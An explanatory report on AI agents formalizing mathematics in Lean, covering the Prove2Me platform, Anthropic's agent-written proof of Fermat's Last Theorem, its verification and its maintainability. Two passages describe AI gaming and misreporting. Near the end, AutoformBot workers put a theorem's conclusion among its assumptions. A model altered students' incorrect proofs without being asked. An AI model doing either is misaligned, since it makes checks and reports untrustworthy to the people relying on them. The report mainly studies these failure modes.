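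The prover in *Turing Agent* (2026) works on the same principle. It lets an agent split a goal only after Lean has verified that the smaller claims imply the original one, and it rechecks finished branches before using them.

Lean's kernel never checks the whole proof at once on Prove2Me, so an error in the server's records could go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* warns that a "Proved" mark is therefore "not yet an end-to-end check". After its agents proved Fermat's theorem on the platform, Anthropic recompiled every card elsewhere and tested the graph for cycles. Anyone who relies on a large result from Prove2Me has reason to do the same.

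### Missions and the statements people read

Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three things a reader must confirm before trusting a Lean repository: the proofs compile, they contain no cheats such as extra axioms, and the formal statements match the informal claims. Prove2Me's server checks the first two. A person must check the third, but no one can read tens of thousands of agent-written lemmas.

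A Prove2Me mission is a project with a fixed set of statements for people to read. These are a goal theorem, the definitions it depends on, and milestones, which are the main lemmas along the way. A human captain proposes the mission, and the captain's agent writes the Lean in a private draft, where errors are still easy to fix. The captain must then confirm each statement with a separate click, which is meant to stop people from approving a whole batch unread. The server publishes the statements permanently, and a moderator reviews the mission before it opens.

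After that, agents can add as many intermediate lemmas as they like without anyone auditing them. A badly worded lemma may waste effort, but it can't change what the goal means or make a false goal provable. In the sensitivity mission, the captain had to read only the goal, its definitions and four milestones, whereas any of the about 5,900 declarations in RepoProver's textbook might have needed reading. The weak point is the captain, because a click doesn't show that the captain checked anything.

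A mission on Prove2Me's front page shows the judgement involved. Its goal is the known theorem that multiplying two large n × n matrices takes fewer than about n^2.3737 operations. The source states some of its lemmas as limits, which finite constructions may approach but never reach, while the platform's existing definition requires a finite construction. The captain therefore claims every value strictly below each limit, and argues that the final result needs nothing more. The captain also warns provers that treating overlapping blocks as separate would make a bound too strong.

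Many captains can't read Lean, so the platform offers a read-back. A separate agent receives the Lean statement and its definitions and translates the statement into ordinary mathematics, which the captain compares with the original text. The agent doesn't see the original, so it can't simply repeat what the statement was supposed to mean.

Chen and colleagues show a read-back for a mission on one of Paul Erdős's problems, about writing n! as a product of distinct integers larger than n. The Lean statement is a single line that links two specially defined properties of n and a larger number M. GPT-5.6 Sol expanded it into the claim that some set of distinct integers from n + 1 to M has product n! exactly when some such set has product M!/(n!)². This makes sense because the integers from n + 1 to M multiply to M!/n!, so removing a set with product n! leaves one with product M!/(n!)². The read-back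 also includes details that an informal statement would leave out: the two sets need not be related, an empty set has product 1, and the claim includes n = 0.

A read-back can miss errors, as one did with the faulty statement about Fresnel integrals in *Beyond LLM Judge*. Chen and colleagues report no error rate for their read-backs. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, urge mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements. Reading a statement takes much less skill than writing a proof, and a captain who can read Lean statements has a second check on the agent's translation.

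### The 43% figure

Chen and colleagues argue that automatic checks are not enough, citing an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful. The figure comes from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), whose setting was very different from Prove2Me.

Their system used Lean to choose between candidate answers to 378 short-answer problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter model translated each problem and answer into Lean, and the system proved 314 of the resulting statements. A program sorted these into categories, and one person reviewed 45 of the statements by hand. The reviewer found all six arithmetic identities faithful to the original problems and all six "structural" statements unfaithful. In one problem, for example, the answer was 129, and the Lean version asserted only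 that some number n is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true but unrelated to the problem.

Bourigault and colleagues then weighted the results by the size of each category to get 43%. A dozen checked statements therefore represent nearly three quarters of the proofs, and the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The researchers call the audit diagnostic and do not claim that their results apply to agents that search a library and revise their work.

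Later measurements are lower and depend heavily on the task. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) looks for statements under which Lean accepts two different answers to one question, a clear sign of a bad translation. It flagged 1.8% of problems when GPT-5.6 Sol had written the statements. This is probably a minimum, because the method misses every other kind of error. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. The student's mistake often would not compile, and the model corrected it without being asked.

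The 43% figure is therefore a poor guide to what current agents produce. The Washington group's study of RepoProver's textbook is a better reason for an audit. It found many apparent divergences from the book, even though a much stronger model had written the code and other agents had reviewed it.

### Milestones, search, credit and discussion

Milestones limit what people have to read, and they also keep agents from formalizing one lemma in several incompatible ways. One agent might list eigenvalues in decreasing order while another leaves them unordered, and a proof written for one version won't work with the other. RepoProver's agents had a similar problem with partitions. Each milestone pairs the lemma's wording, usually copied from the source, with the card that the captain has approved as its official version. Agents start from the list of milestones, so they work on a shared statement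 instead of writing their own. The captain's approval also guards against errors near the bottom of the graph, which every sketch above them would inherit.

Milestones help only with lemmas that the captain thought of in advance. Two agents can still post the same smaller lemma in different forms. The list also steers agents towards the source's own proof. A mission based on Huang's paper includes Cauchy's theorem as a milestone, although Huang's theorem has a shorter proof that doesn't need it.

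The cards from all missions form one library, which Chen and colleagues call Formalpedia. Agents are instructed to search its descriptions before they post a new statement, so that they don't prove what somebody has already proved. One mission can also reuse work from another. For example, the goal of the matrix multiplication mission reuses the definition from an earlier mission on a slightly weaker bound, and the mission's captain lists several other pieces that are already on the platform.

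The search covers only cards, though, so other agents can't see a helper lemma inside a proof file and may write it again. Agents also write the descriptions, and outside the audited core nobody has to check that they match the Lean. A wrong description can hide a useful theorem from a search or mislead a person browsing the library, but it can't damage a proof, because Lean uses the statement itself.

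Contributors earn credit for proving a card and for proposing a statement that other proofs later import. Chen and colleagues compare the second kind of credit to citation. Without it, a contributor who wanted credit would have little reason to state a lemma in a form that others could use. But it might also encourage people to have their agents post many small lemmas in the hope that somebody imports them. Chen and colleagues expect low-quality and malicious submissions on an open platform. They suggest a reputation system as one possible defence but have not built one.

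The discussion channel is meant to keep agents from repeating one another's failed attempts. Agents post progress, partial results and lessons there, and two agents used it to exchange their latest findings in the mission on matrix completion. Rammal and colleagues' test of their trace analyzer suggests that such notes help, but Chen and colleagues did not run a comparable test of the channel or of any other single feature of Prove2Me.

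### Completed missions

By early September 2026, Prove2Me's front page listed 101 completed missions and 27 open ones. Chen and colleagues' Columbia project page gives a count of 186 open missions from a week earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the front page. Their paper describes four missions completed between mid-June and the end of July and compares them with RepoProver's textbook.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Stated cost | Models |
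|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoProver: algebraic combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | 30,000 runs | 7 | $100,000 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
| Prove2Me: exact matrix completion, a research paper | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 |
| Prove2Me: Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem on randomized computation | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Prove2Me: *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
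| Prove2Me: *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, a textbook | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The reported costs differ enormously, but they measure different things. RepoProver's figure is an estimate of what its tokens would cost at a provider's prices. For Prove2Me, Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of people involved by $200, the approximate price of a month's subscription. A subscription can provide far more computing than the same money would buy by the token, and they don't report how many tokens the missions used.

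RepoProver runs can't be compared directly with Prove2Me agents either, because a run was one short task, whereas an agent may have worked for days. Line counts are not quite comparable, because every proof file on Prove2Me repeats the statement from its card. Chen and colleagues also don't report how much of each textbook its mission covered. Still, the table shows that a few people with ordinary subscriptions can, in two weeks, produce a formalization about as long as RepoProver's.

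Anthropic describes a similar result. Its researchers used three personal Claude Max subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which asserts that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. The experiment was small, and nobody gave the same agents the same theorem with an ordinary repository, so the time saved by the platform, if any, is unknown. The account is also not independent, since Tianyi Peng, whose Columbia group designed Prove2Me, works at Anthropic.

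Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the main problem with the table is that the Prove2Me missions had both stronger models and a system designed for many agents, so the data can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require testing the same model with different harnesses, which they leave to future work.

Later events suggest the models account for a good part of the difference. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports working with collaborators that autumn to formalize several results about fluid flow and diffusion. Each project had between 208,000 and 414,000 lines and took roughly two days or less. Liehr and colleagues needed special workflows to formalize their own papers in February and March 2026, but by November they considered such workflows largely unnecessary.

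DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, goes further than the paper by presenting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as evidence that the environments in which agents work "matter as much as the models themselves". Its main support is that earlier attempts at the theorem without the platform had failed.

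## The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem: failed attempts and the successful run

*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic's announcement of 4 September 2026, describes the failed attempts behind DAPLab's argument in only two sentences. The agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, and its agents finished the proof in eleven days.

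Anthropic estimates that about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding generated boilerplate, come from the failed attempts. The proof has about 10.5 million such lines, so the failed attempts supplied roughly 700,000, more than five times the length of RepoProver's textbook. Agents that wrote this much usable Lean could evidently prove theorems, which fits the explanation that the attempts failed because of poor coordination. But Anthropic has published no logs of these attempts, and it does not say how many there were, how long they ran, which model and how many agents they used, or what tools the agents used to share their work.

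### The proof the agents followed

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. A reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles took about a year to close it, working partly with Richard Taylor. The agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of the corrected proof.

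The argument assumes that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ has a solution for some prime exponent p and studies the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), named after Gerhard Frey. For each prime ℓ, one can count the solutions of the curve's equation modulo ℓ and subtract the count from ℓ. The curve is modular if the resulting numbers, apart from a few exceptions, are the coefficients of a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. Wiles's work shows that the Frey curve would have to be modular. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then gives a modular form whose coefficients agree with the curve's numbers modulo p and whose level, a whole number that describes its symmetry, is 2. No suitable form has level 2, so the solution cannot exist.

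These steps rely on several deep theorems, which the agents proved only in the special cases they needed. Much of the work concerns the curve's mod p representation, an algebraic object that determines the curve's numbers modulo p.

| Part of the proof | What it contributes | When the agents finished it |
|---|---|---|
| Langlands–Tunnell theorem | A first modular form that matches the Frey curve modulo 3 | Day 11, 11:05 am |
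| 3–5 switch | A way to work modulo 5 when the argument modulo 3 breaks down | Day 2 |
| Modularity lifting | Extends a match modulo 3 or 5 to a full match, so that the curve is modular | Day 11, 10:00 pm |
| Mazur's theorem | Shows that the mod p representation is irreducible, as Ribet's theorem requires | Day 5 |
| Ribet's level lowering | A form of level 2 that matches the curve modulo p | Day 11, 10:00 pm |

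The agents could prove parts of the argument out of order, because a sketch on Prove2Me can import unproved statements. They finished the 3–5 switch nine days before the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which comes earlier in the argument. By day 9, they had completed all sixteen steps of another component, the Eichler–Shimura congruence, but those steps still depended on one unproved foundational result.

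Kevin Buzzard, who leads Imperial's project on the same theorem, points out in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that the new argument works only for exponents of 17 or more. An earlier Lean project had already proved the theorem for odd regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37. Anthropic's agents adapted 106 files from that project and Imperial's, and took the opening reduction from Imperial's blueprint.

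### Eleven days in August

The team launched the run in the early hours of 7 August, using what Anthropic calls "a new harness based on Prove2Me", which also built on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The run used an internal research model that Anthropic considers roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. A person wrote the goal theorem as one line of Lean, and dozens of agents wrote everything else, including the intermediate statements.

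The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end, an average of one every 31 seconds. Each theorem was a card on the platform. The proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas, each for use within a single file.

People occasionally told the agents which parts of the mathematics to prioritize, or encouraged them. Tianyi Peng, who started the project, told them that the "Jacobian as a scheme", a geometric object attached to a curve, sounded like a high priority, and asked them to finish Mazur's theorem soon. Such messages contain no proofs, and Anthropic has published only a few of them.

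On day 6, a human reviewer who was reading the proof as it grew remarked that the agents had not used the usual argument by Mazur. Although the graph recorded every dependency, an agent had to reread the finished cards to work out which published argument they followed. It agreed with the reviewer that they followed Mazur's 1977 paper instead of his 1978 paper.

The agents wrote about six billion tokens. That much output would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price, according to The Next Web's news article *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The estimate leaves out everything the agents read. Output made up only about $14,000 of RepoProver's $100,000 bill, and if its share was similar in the Fermat run, the total would have been about $2 million at list prices. Anthropic pays less than that for its own computing and has not published the run's actual cost.

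The Fermat agents wrote about 570 tokens for each line of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, compared with about 4,300 for RepoProver. A stronger model probably explains part of the difference, and so does repetition in the code, since copied lines need little new reasoning.

### Checking statements before proving them

Anthropic published a few dozen excerpts from the agents' reasoning and written updates, most of them chosen by Claude. The excerpts show how the agents worked but not how often each kind of event occurred. Anthropic does not report how many false statements the agents wrote or how many of these their checks missed.

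Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. For example, one card from day 2 listed (5, 9), (5, −10) and a point at infinity as the rational points of the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. The reviewing agent confirmed that the first two are on the curve by putting x = 5 into the right side, which gives 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90, the same as the left side for y = 9 and y = −10. It relied on its memory of published tables for the claim that there are no other points.

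Cards on Prove2Me are permanent, so the agents had to replace any that turned out to be false. At 10:10 am on day 9, an agent found that a statement labelled K1 was false. By 12:54 pm the agents had corrected it and proved everything in that branch. The agent that recorded this mentioned the third edition of one statement and the sixth version of another, so corrections were probably routine. RepoProver's agents had handled their wrongly defined map much less well, leaving notes and moving on.

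Reviewers made mistakes too. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. It had relied on a general argument, and another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a specific case. Nobody had started proving the lemma yet.

A second case came about an hour and a half before the end of the run. An agent had approved a lemma that involved cancelling a multiplication by r, and another agent objected. Such cancellation can fail because two different maps into the geometric objects in this lemma can agree after multiplication by r, just as 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock both give 2 when doubled. The first agent rechecked its reasoning, found the error and decided to post a correction. Earlier that day, an agent had made a similar mistake in its own work and caught it within a few lines.

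All the agents used the same model, so they may well have shared weaknesses of this kind. A second reviewer is more useful if it checks in a different way, for example by calculating a case. Lean would have rejected any attempted proof of either false lemma, so the reviews saved the agents time but weren't needed to ensure that the final theorem was correct.

### Estimates, shortcuts and a stale status

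The agents shared a plan with time estimates for each part, and the estimates were often far too high. On the morning of day 5, the plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem. The agents cut this to a week or less that afternoon, and they finished at about 9:40 that evening.

Five days later, one agent labeled a step in the Langlands–Tunnell theorem "weeks" and handed it to another. The second agent had a 7,300-line proof accepted two hours and sixteen minutes later. It explained that one of its earlier proofs already contained most of the hard mathematics. The estimates may reflect how long such work takes people, since that is what most of the models' training text describes.

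Estimates could also be too low, and tracing what a lemma depended on was more informative than its time estimate. On day 4, an agent examined a lemma that another agent had estimated at a few days' work and found that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the plan expected to take months. The agent found a shortcut that worked for the Frey curve, but not for the more general lemma on the card.

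The results already on the platform affected how the agents proved things. On day 9, an agent working on a lemma about a group of n symmetries found an elegant argument. The symmetries permute the zeros of a certain function on a circle, and none of them leaves a zero where it is, so n must divide the number of zeros. The argument needed an exact count of the zeros, which no card supplied, so the agent went back to its original plan. On day 10, a reviewer pointed out that a statement that seemed to need a lot of work followed in a few lines from two lemmas that agents had already proved.

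The agents learned about one another's progress by querying the platform. On day 5, three of them noticed within 25 seconds of each other that the platform had marked a key part of Mazur's work as proved. One accepted proof can complete a long chain of cards. At 10:00:57 pm on 17 August, the proof of the last open statement completed, within seconds, a chain running through modularity lifting and Ribet's theorem to Fermat's Last Theorem.

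About three minutes after the theorem closed, one agent still had it listed as open because its reading of the graph did not include the end of this chain. The agent inferred that the proof might be finishing at that moment, and queried the platform directly before reporting anything. The stale status did no harm at the end, but earlier in a run a stale status could send an agent to a task that another had already finished.

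### The dip on day 7

The number of proved theorems in Anthropic's graph falls on day 7, although nobody deleted a proof. The graph counts only cards on which the final theorem depends. If the agents replace a lemma's sketch that relies on 200 proved cards with one that relies on only 50 of them, the count falls by 150, but all 200 proofs remain available on the platform. Anthropic attributes the dip to a change of this kind.

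By the end, the platform had about 30,300 proved theorems from the run. The final proof used 29,511 of them, leaving about 800, or less than 3%, unused. In RepoProver, by contrast, only 20% of the tokens went into changes that reached the main branch. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a count of proved theorems leaves out abandoned statements and failed proof attempts, and Anthropic has not published the share of tokens that went into those.

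### Verification after the final card

When Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, Lean had checked each card separately but not the whole argument at once. About 25 minutes later, a team member asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. An agent replied that the accurate wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

Four checks followed.

| Check | What it tested |
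|---|---|
| Recompilation of all 29,511 cards outside the platform, 18 August | Each proof compiles from source and matches its card, and the dependency graph has no cycles |
| A single build of the whole proof, 19 August | The theorem depends on exactly Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorry`, and it implies Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| comparator | The statement is identical to one in a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and the kernel accepts the entire proof again |
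| nanoda | A separate version of the kernel, written in Rust, accepts every declaration |

An agent had estimated that removing duplicates for the single build would take about a week, but the team had the build running in two days.

Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's word. According to The Next Web, he also checked for cheating by having an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof and inspecting the 100 or so lines it found, which defined a convenience tactic. Buzzard considers it extremely unlikely that the agents finished the proof with a hack, since the code plainly develops the mathematics it needs.

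He also mentioned, as reassurance, that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness problem in the version used. That turned out to be weaker evidence than it seemed. On 9 September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that had let the security firm produce a fake proof of the same theorem that passed checking. The bug affects all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the Fermat project moved from 4.30 to 4.33. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's agents exploited it, but the bug makes nanoda's result more valuable, because a false proof would have to get past two separately written kernels.

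The final statement is elementary enough for a person to check in a minute, but the 29,511 theorems behind it are much harder to check. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares selected parts of the code with the papers they come from. One AI agent looked for differences and another challenged its findings. Many of the Lean results cover only the Frey curve or use different definitions from the papers.

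For instance, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define a modular curve by several equivalent geometric properties, including the existence of a certain map onto the curve. The Lean definition requires only that the curve's numbers match a modular form's coefficients, and the audit found no theorem in the code that connects the two definitions. None of the differences Asher examined was a mathematical error. They also can't weaken the final theorem, because its statement involves only whole numbers.

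### What changed between the attempts

Anthropic's accounts do not support The Next Web's claim that the failed attempts and the successful run used the same agents and weights, with the platform as "the only variable". They don't identify the earlier model, and they describe the harness as new. If the platform had been the only change, the difference in results would be good evidence for Prove2Me.

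| | Failed attempts | Successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workspace | Not Prove2Me, otherwise unknown | Prove2Me |
| Harness | Unknown | New, based on Prove2Me and Claude Code |
| Model | Some version of Claude | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Number of agents | Unknown | Dozens |
| Output tokens | Unknown | About six billion |
| Length | Unknown | Eleven days |
| Instructions | Unknown | Unknown, except for a few messages from Peng |
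| Earlier work reused | Unknown | Code from the failed attempts, and 106 files adapted from other projects |

Anthropic's timeline shows that the eleven-day run used the Prove2Me-based harness from the start, and the hourly counts of proved theorems begin on day 1. Some reports instead place the switch to Prove2Me during the run. A Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *姚班校友主导，Claude攻克费马大定理首个完整形式化证明*, describes the agents falling into disorder early in the run and recovering once the team brought in the platform. The wording of Anthropic's announcement allows this reading.

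A recovery after switching platforms in the middle of a run would have been stronger evidence for the platform than a success in a separate attempt, because the team would probably have kept the same model and instructions. Between attempts, other things could have changed too, including what the researchers had learned from the failures.

The successful run also had a head start of unknown size. On the first day, the agents proved the existence of the Taylor–Wiles primes, auxiliary primes that modularity lifting requires, and by the second day they had finished the 3–5 switch. Some of this speed may have come from code from the earlier attempts. Anthropic does not say which parts of the proof contain the 7%, or when the agents added it.

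Even if the model was the same throughout, the comparison could show only that the environment made a difference. Testing DAPLab's claim that environments matter as much as models would also require running a weaker or stronger model on Prove2Me. The closest controlled evidence so far is Rammal and colleagues' small experiment on Stanley's book, where the choice of model mattered more than any one component of the harness.

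Other parts of the new harness may also have contributed to the success. Chen and colleagues designed Prove2Me so that nobody has to review intermediate statements, but in the Fermat run other agents usually reviewed them. Agents could do the same in an ordinary repository, and this might have helped the failed attempts if false statements caused much of the damage there.

Even so, the platform probably helped. Anthropic credits the platform's graph with helping the agents choose what to prove next and compensating for their deteriorating memory of a long project. An up-to-date record of what is proved and what is still open should prevent the failure Anthropic describes, in which agents lose track of the project's state. But agents may not need Prove2Me to keep such a record. Rammal and colleagues' orchestrator kept a dependency graph of tasks alongside an ordinary repository, though nobody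 has tried that design on a proof of this size.

Arithmetic supports the case for compiling proofs separately. RepoProver's merge queue accepted one change about every three minutes and still held up the agents. At that rate, merging 30,300 theorems one at a time would have taken two months. Builds would also have slowed as the code grew. Buzzard reports on Xena that the finished proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on a 96-core machine. Testing changes in batches would shorten the wait, and so would Lean's modules, which avoid rebuilding other files when a proof changes. Anthropic has not said whether the failed attempts used either.

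## The Fermat code compared with libraries written for reuse

The Fermat code completely proves its theorem, but other projects would find it hard to build on. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude how the code compared with Imperial's project on the same theorem, and what might keep it out of Mathlib. Anthropic published parts of the answer, which describe the code's defects in detail.

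A model's review of its own work deserves some suspicion, but much of this one consists of counts that anyone with the repository can repeat. Outsiders have confirmed a few of the basic counts. Claude counted 60,474 files, and Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's main developers, counted 60,475 in a post about the proof's performance. Buzzard's line count also agrees with Claude's. The figures on duplication come from Claude alone.

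| | Fermat code | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 13.5 million | about 2.2 million |
| Median file length | 63 lines | 186 lines |
| Files over 1,500 lines | more than 900 | 2 |
| Overrides of Lean's computation limit | in about 11,700 files | 5 lines |
| Clean build on 96 cores | 5 hours 52 minutes | about 18 minutes |

The last Mathlib figure follows from Buzzard's report that the proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so about half the files hold only a statement, and the low median length doesn't show that the proofs are short. If nearly all the lines are in the 29,511 proof files, the average proof file has about 450 lines.

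### Why the agents kept rewriting the same lemmas

An average proof file contains 18 helper lemmas. Roughly two in five theorem statements in these files also appear word for word in another proof file. About a fifth of the lines in proof files are exact copies of code found elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Counting lemmas that agents reworded slightly would raise these figures.

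Claude's explanation is that the agents proved each card in isolation, and Prove2Me's rules make this convincing. Suppose an agent proving card A needs a small fact about polynomials and proves it as a helper lemma in its own file. A second agent, working on card B, needs the same fact. B's proof can import A's statement but not A's proof, so it can't use the helper even if the second agent knows about it. The agent can post the fact as a new card or write the lemma again in its own file. A new card needs a description and can never change, and in this run other agents usually checked it. Writing the lemma again was probably less trouble, though that is an inference from the platform's design.

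Anthropic also credits Prove2Me's search with helping agents reuse results and find a simpler proof. This is compatible with Claude's duplication figures, because the search covers cards and the figures cover only the contents of proof files. How often agents posted the same card twice is unknown.

Without the copied lines and the roughly 3 million lines of generated boilerplate, the code would still have about 8 million lines, more than three times as many as Mathlib, so duplication is not the main reason it is so long. Copying helped during the run because an agent could change a helper lemma in its own file without breaking another agent's proof. But it makes the code harder to maintain later, when somebody has to update 300 copies of a lemma instead of one.

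### Theorems that cover only what Fermat needs

The code proves restricted versions of the theorems of Ribet, Wiles, Mazur, and Langlands and Tunnell. The project's documentation warns against citing any of them as formalizations of the full classical results. Mathlib's contributors, by contrast, prefer a single general version of each theorem.

Some of the definitions are restricted too. An elliptic curve has many equations, since replacing x by x + 1, for example, changes the equation but not the curve. The Fermat code defines modularity as a property of a chosen equation, so a later user may first have to prove that modularity doesn't depend on that choice.

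Asher describes a narrower case, the definition of what it means for a mod p representation to be modular at a given level. The Lean definition applies only to Frey curves, which the finished theorem shows do not exist. A lemma about these curves is a legitimate step in a proof by contradiction, but outside that proof there are no curves for it to apply to.

The main cause is clear enough. The agents had a single goal, and a special case was often much easier to prove, as with the shortcut for the Frey curve that one agent found on day 4. Two other possible causes are speculative:

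- **Permanent cards.** The extra work of replacing a published card may have discouraged agents from generalizing its statement.
- **Training.** Developers train models partly by rewarding proofs that pass a checker, and the checker gives no extra credit for generality. Anthropic's accounts of the Fermat run don't discuss the model's training.

Prove2Me does give credit for statements that other proofs import, but there is no evidence on whether this affected what the agents did.

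### Comments removed before release

The published code has no comments because the team removed them before release, a documented choice. The agents' comments mixed mathematics with project bookkeeping. Keeping them would not have satisfied Mathlib, which requires a short explanation of every definition and major theorem, because the agents never wrote their comments to follow that rule.

The helper lemmas also have machine-generated names, possibly because Lean does not allow two declarations with the same full name in one build. A lemma that appears in 300 separate files needs 300 different names once the files are combined.

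The release includes a document for readers that states how strong a version of each named theorem the code proves. Anthropic also supplied web pages, and Buzzard wrote on Xena that he found them easier to explore than the code. Lean could be slow to jump between files, even on a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The work of keeping it running

Lean and Mathlib change often, so code that depends on them has to be updated. When the team moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%) had to change. Of these, 5,672 (19% of the total) needed individual repair, and the other 1,948 presumably needed only bulk edits. Claude gives no comparable figure for another project, so it is hard to tell whether 26% is unusually high. Duplication probably added to the work, because a change that breaks one copy of a lemma is likely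 to break the others.

The code already has generated preambles that protect it against some kinds of change. These blocks of settings switch off some of Lean's automatic rules and make up 31% of the code's bytes. Lean's `simp` tactic simplifies an expression using every suitable rule in the imported files. If a new import adds a rule, for example, `simp` may produce a different expression and the next step of the proof may fail. A preamble prevents this by turning off the new rule.

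The team probably needed the preambles to combine thousands of separately checked files into a single build, but Claude's assessment describes only what the preambles do, not why they were added. They can't keep the code working when Mathlib renames or removes a lemma.

Lean also limits how much computation each declaration can use. The Fermat project raises the standard limit twentyfold, and about 11,700 files override that setting, some raising the limit to as much as 2,000 times the standard and some removing it. This let the agents finish slow proofs without improving them, which may partly explain why a clean build takes nearly six hours.

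### Mathlib's entry rules and its queue

Mathlib would reject the code for its style alone. Its rules limit file and line length, require standard headers and documentation, and restrict raising computation limits. Agents could fix many of the violations mechanically.

Mathlib also requires contributors to disclose their use of language models, and according to its contribution page, "it is essential that you understand all the content written by an AI". This rule is harder for the Fermat code to satisfy because no person understands its 10 million lines of uncommented Lean.

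Even good code would wait a long time for review in Mathlib. Claude's assessment cites more than 2,600 open pull requests in mid-2026, and The Next Web reported around 3,000 in September, with more than 600 in the active review queue. It also reported that Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, according to Buzzard, one of its maintainers. Human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor.

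Cleaning up the 10.5 million lines that are not boilerplate and submitting them to Mathlib 3,000 at a time would take 3,500 pull requests, more than its entire backlog. The Mathlib project suggests that projects in a hurry use a separate repository. Claude proposes that people write new Mathlib versions of the most useful parts, using the Fermat code as a reference.

### Imperial's project

Imperial College London's Fermat project was set up to supply Mathlib with new material. People review every change, write the general results to Mathlib's standard and move them into Mathlib as they go. The project's public description, *Fermat's Last Theorem*, credits Richard Taylor with planning essentially the entire route, which is a modern variant of the original proof.

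According to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the project aims to show by 2029 that the theorem follows from results known in the 1980s. It assumes several of these results, including Mazur's theorem on torsion, which limits the points of finite order on an elliptic curve, so its current phase will not produce a full proof. Buzzard has about £1 million for five years. He also promised his funder to add fundamental objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and to create an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. He thinks Anthropic is unlikely to create such a document.

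An undated outside count of the code, *Verification Overview*, lists 1,659 proved theorems and 29 that contain `sorry`. A single `sorry` can stand for a theorem as deep as Mazur's, so the low count doesn't mean the project is nearly finished.

Imperial's code has already proved useful to Anthropic's agents, which adapted files from it, including parts of the machinery for the modularity lifting step. On the other measures, its advantage over Anthropic's code is inferred from how the project works, since Claude's assessment has no figures for duplication or upgrade repairs in Imperial's code. Zhu and colleagues compared the project's handwritten blueprint with its code and found that human upkeep lapses too.

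### Tau Ceti: people plan, agents write and review

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build a reusable library without a person reviewing every change. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, is incubating it with the Mathlib Initiative. People write and review the plans, called roadmaps, and the rules for reviewers. Agents write all the mathematics, and people who find a fault in it file an issue for agents to fix. A new piece of mathematics takes the following path into the library:

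1. A person drafts a roadmap for an area, such as reductive algebraic groups, mostly in ordinary language. AI can help with the draft, but other people must review it.
2. A volunteer runs a worker program, which starts an agent on the volunteer's own Claude or Codex subscription. The worker looks for maintenance and reviewing to do before it starts anything new. It then picks a roadmap and avoids items that somebody else has claimed.
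3. The agent writes the Lean code and submits it as a pull request of at most 3,000 added lines. No new file may exceed 1,250 lines. The change can't depend on another one that is still waiting, so any prerequisites have to go in first.
4. Programs check that the code compiles, follows the style rules and has documentation.
5. AI reviewers judge the change against separate rubrics for correctness, reuse, generality, naming, proof quality and several other aspects. They approve it, ask for changes or block it, and the agent can revise it and ask for another review.
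6. A merge queue tests the change with the current library, checks which axioms it uses and merges it.

Many of these rules address faults found in the Fermat code. Because everything is in one library, an agent can import a helper lemma that another agent has proved, and a reviewer can object to a duplicate. The rubric on generality should catch theorems that cover only one application. The reviewers also have instructions to look for statements with no content and for "pushing around the lump in the carpet", which means moving a difficulty elsewhere without solving it. AutoformBot's workers did this when they put the conclusion of a theorem among its assumptions.

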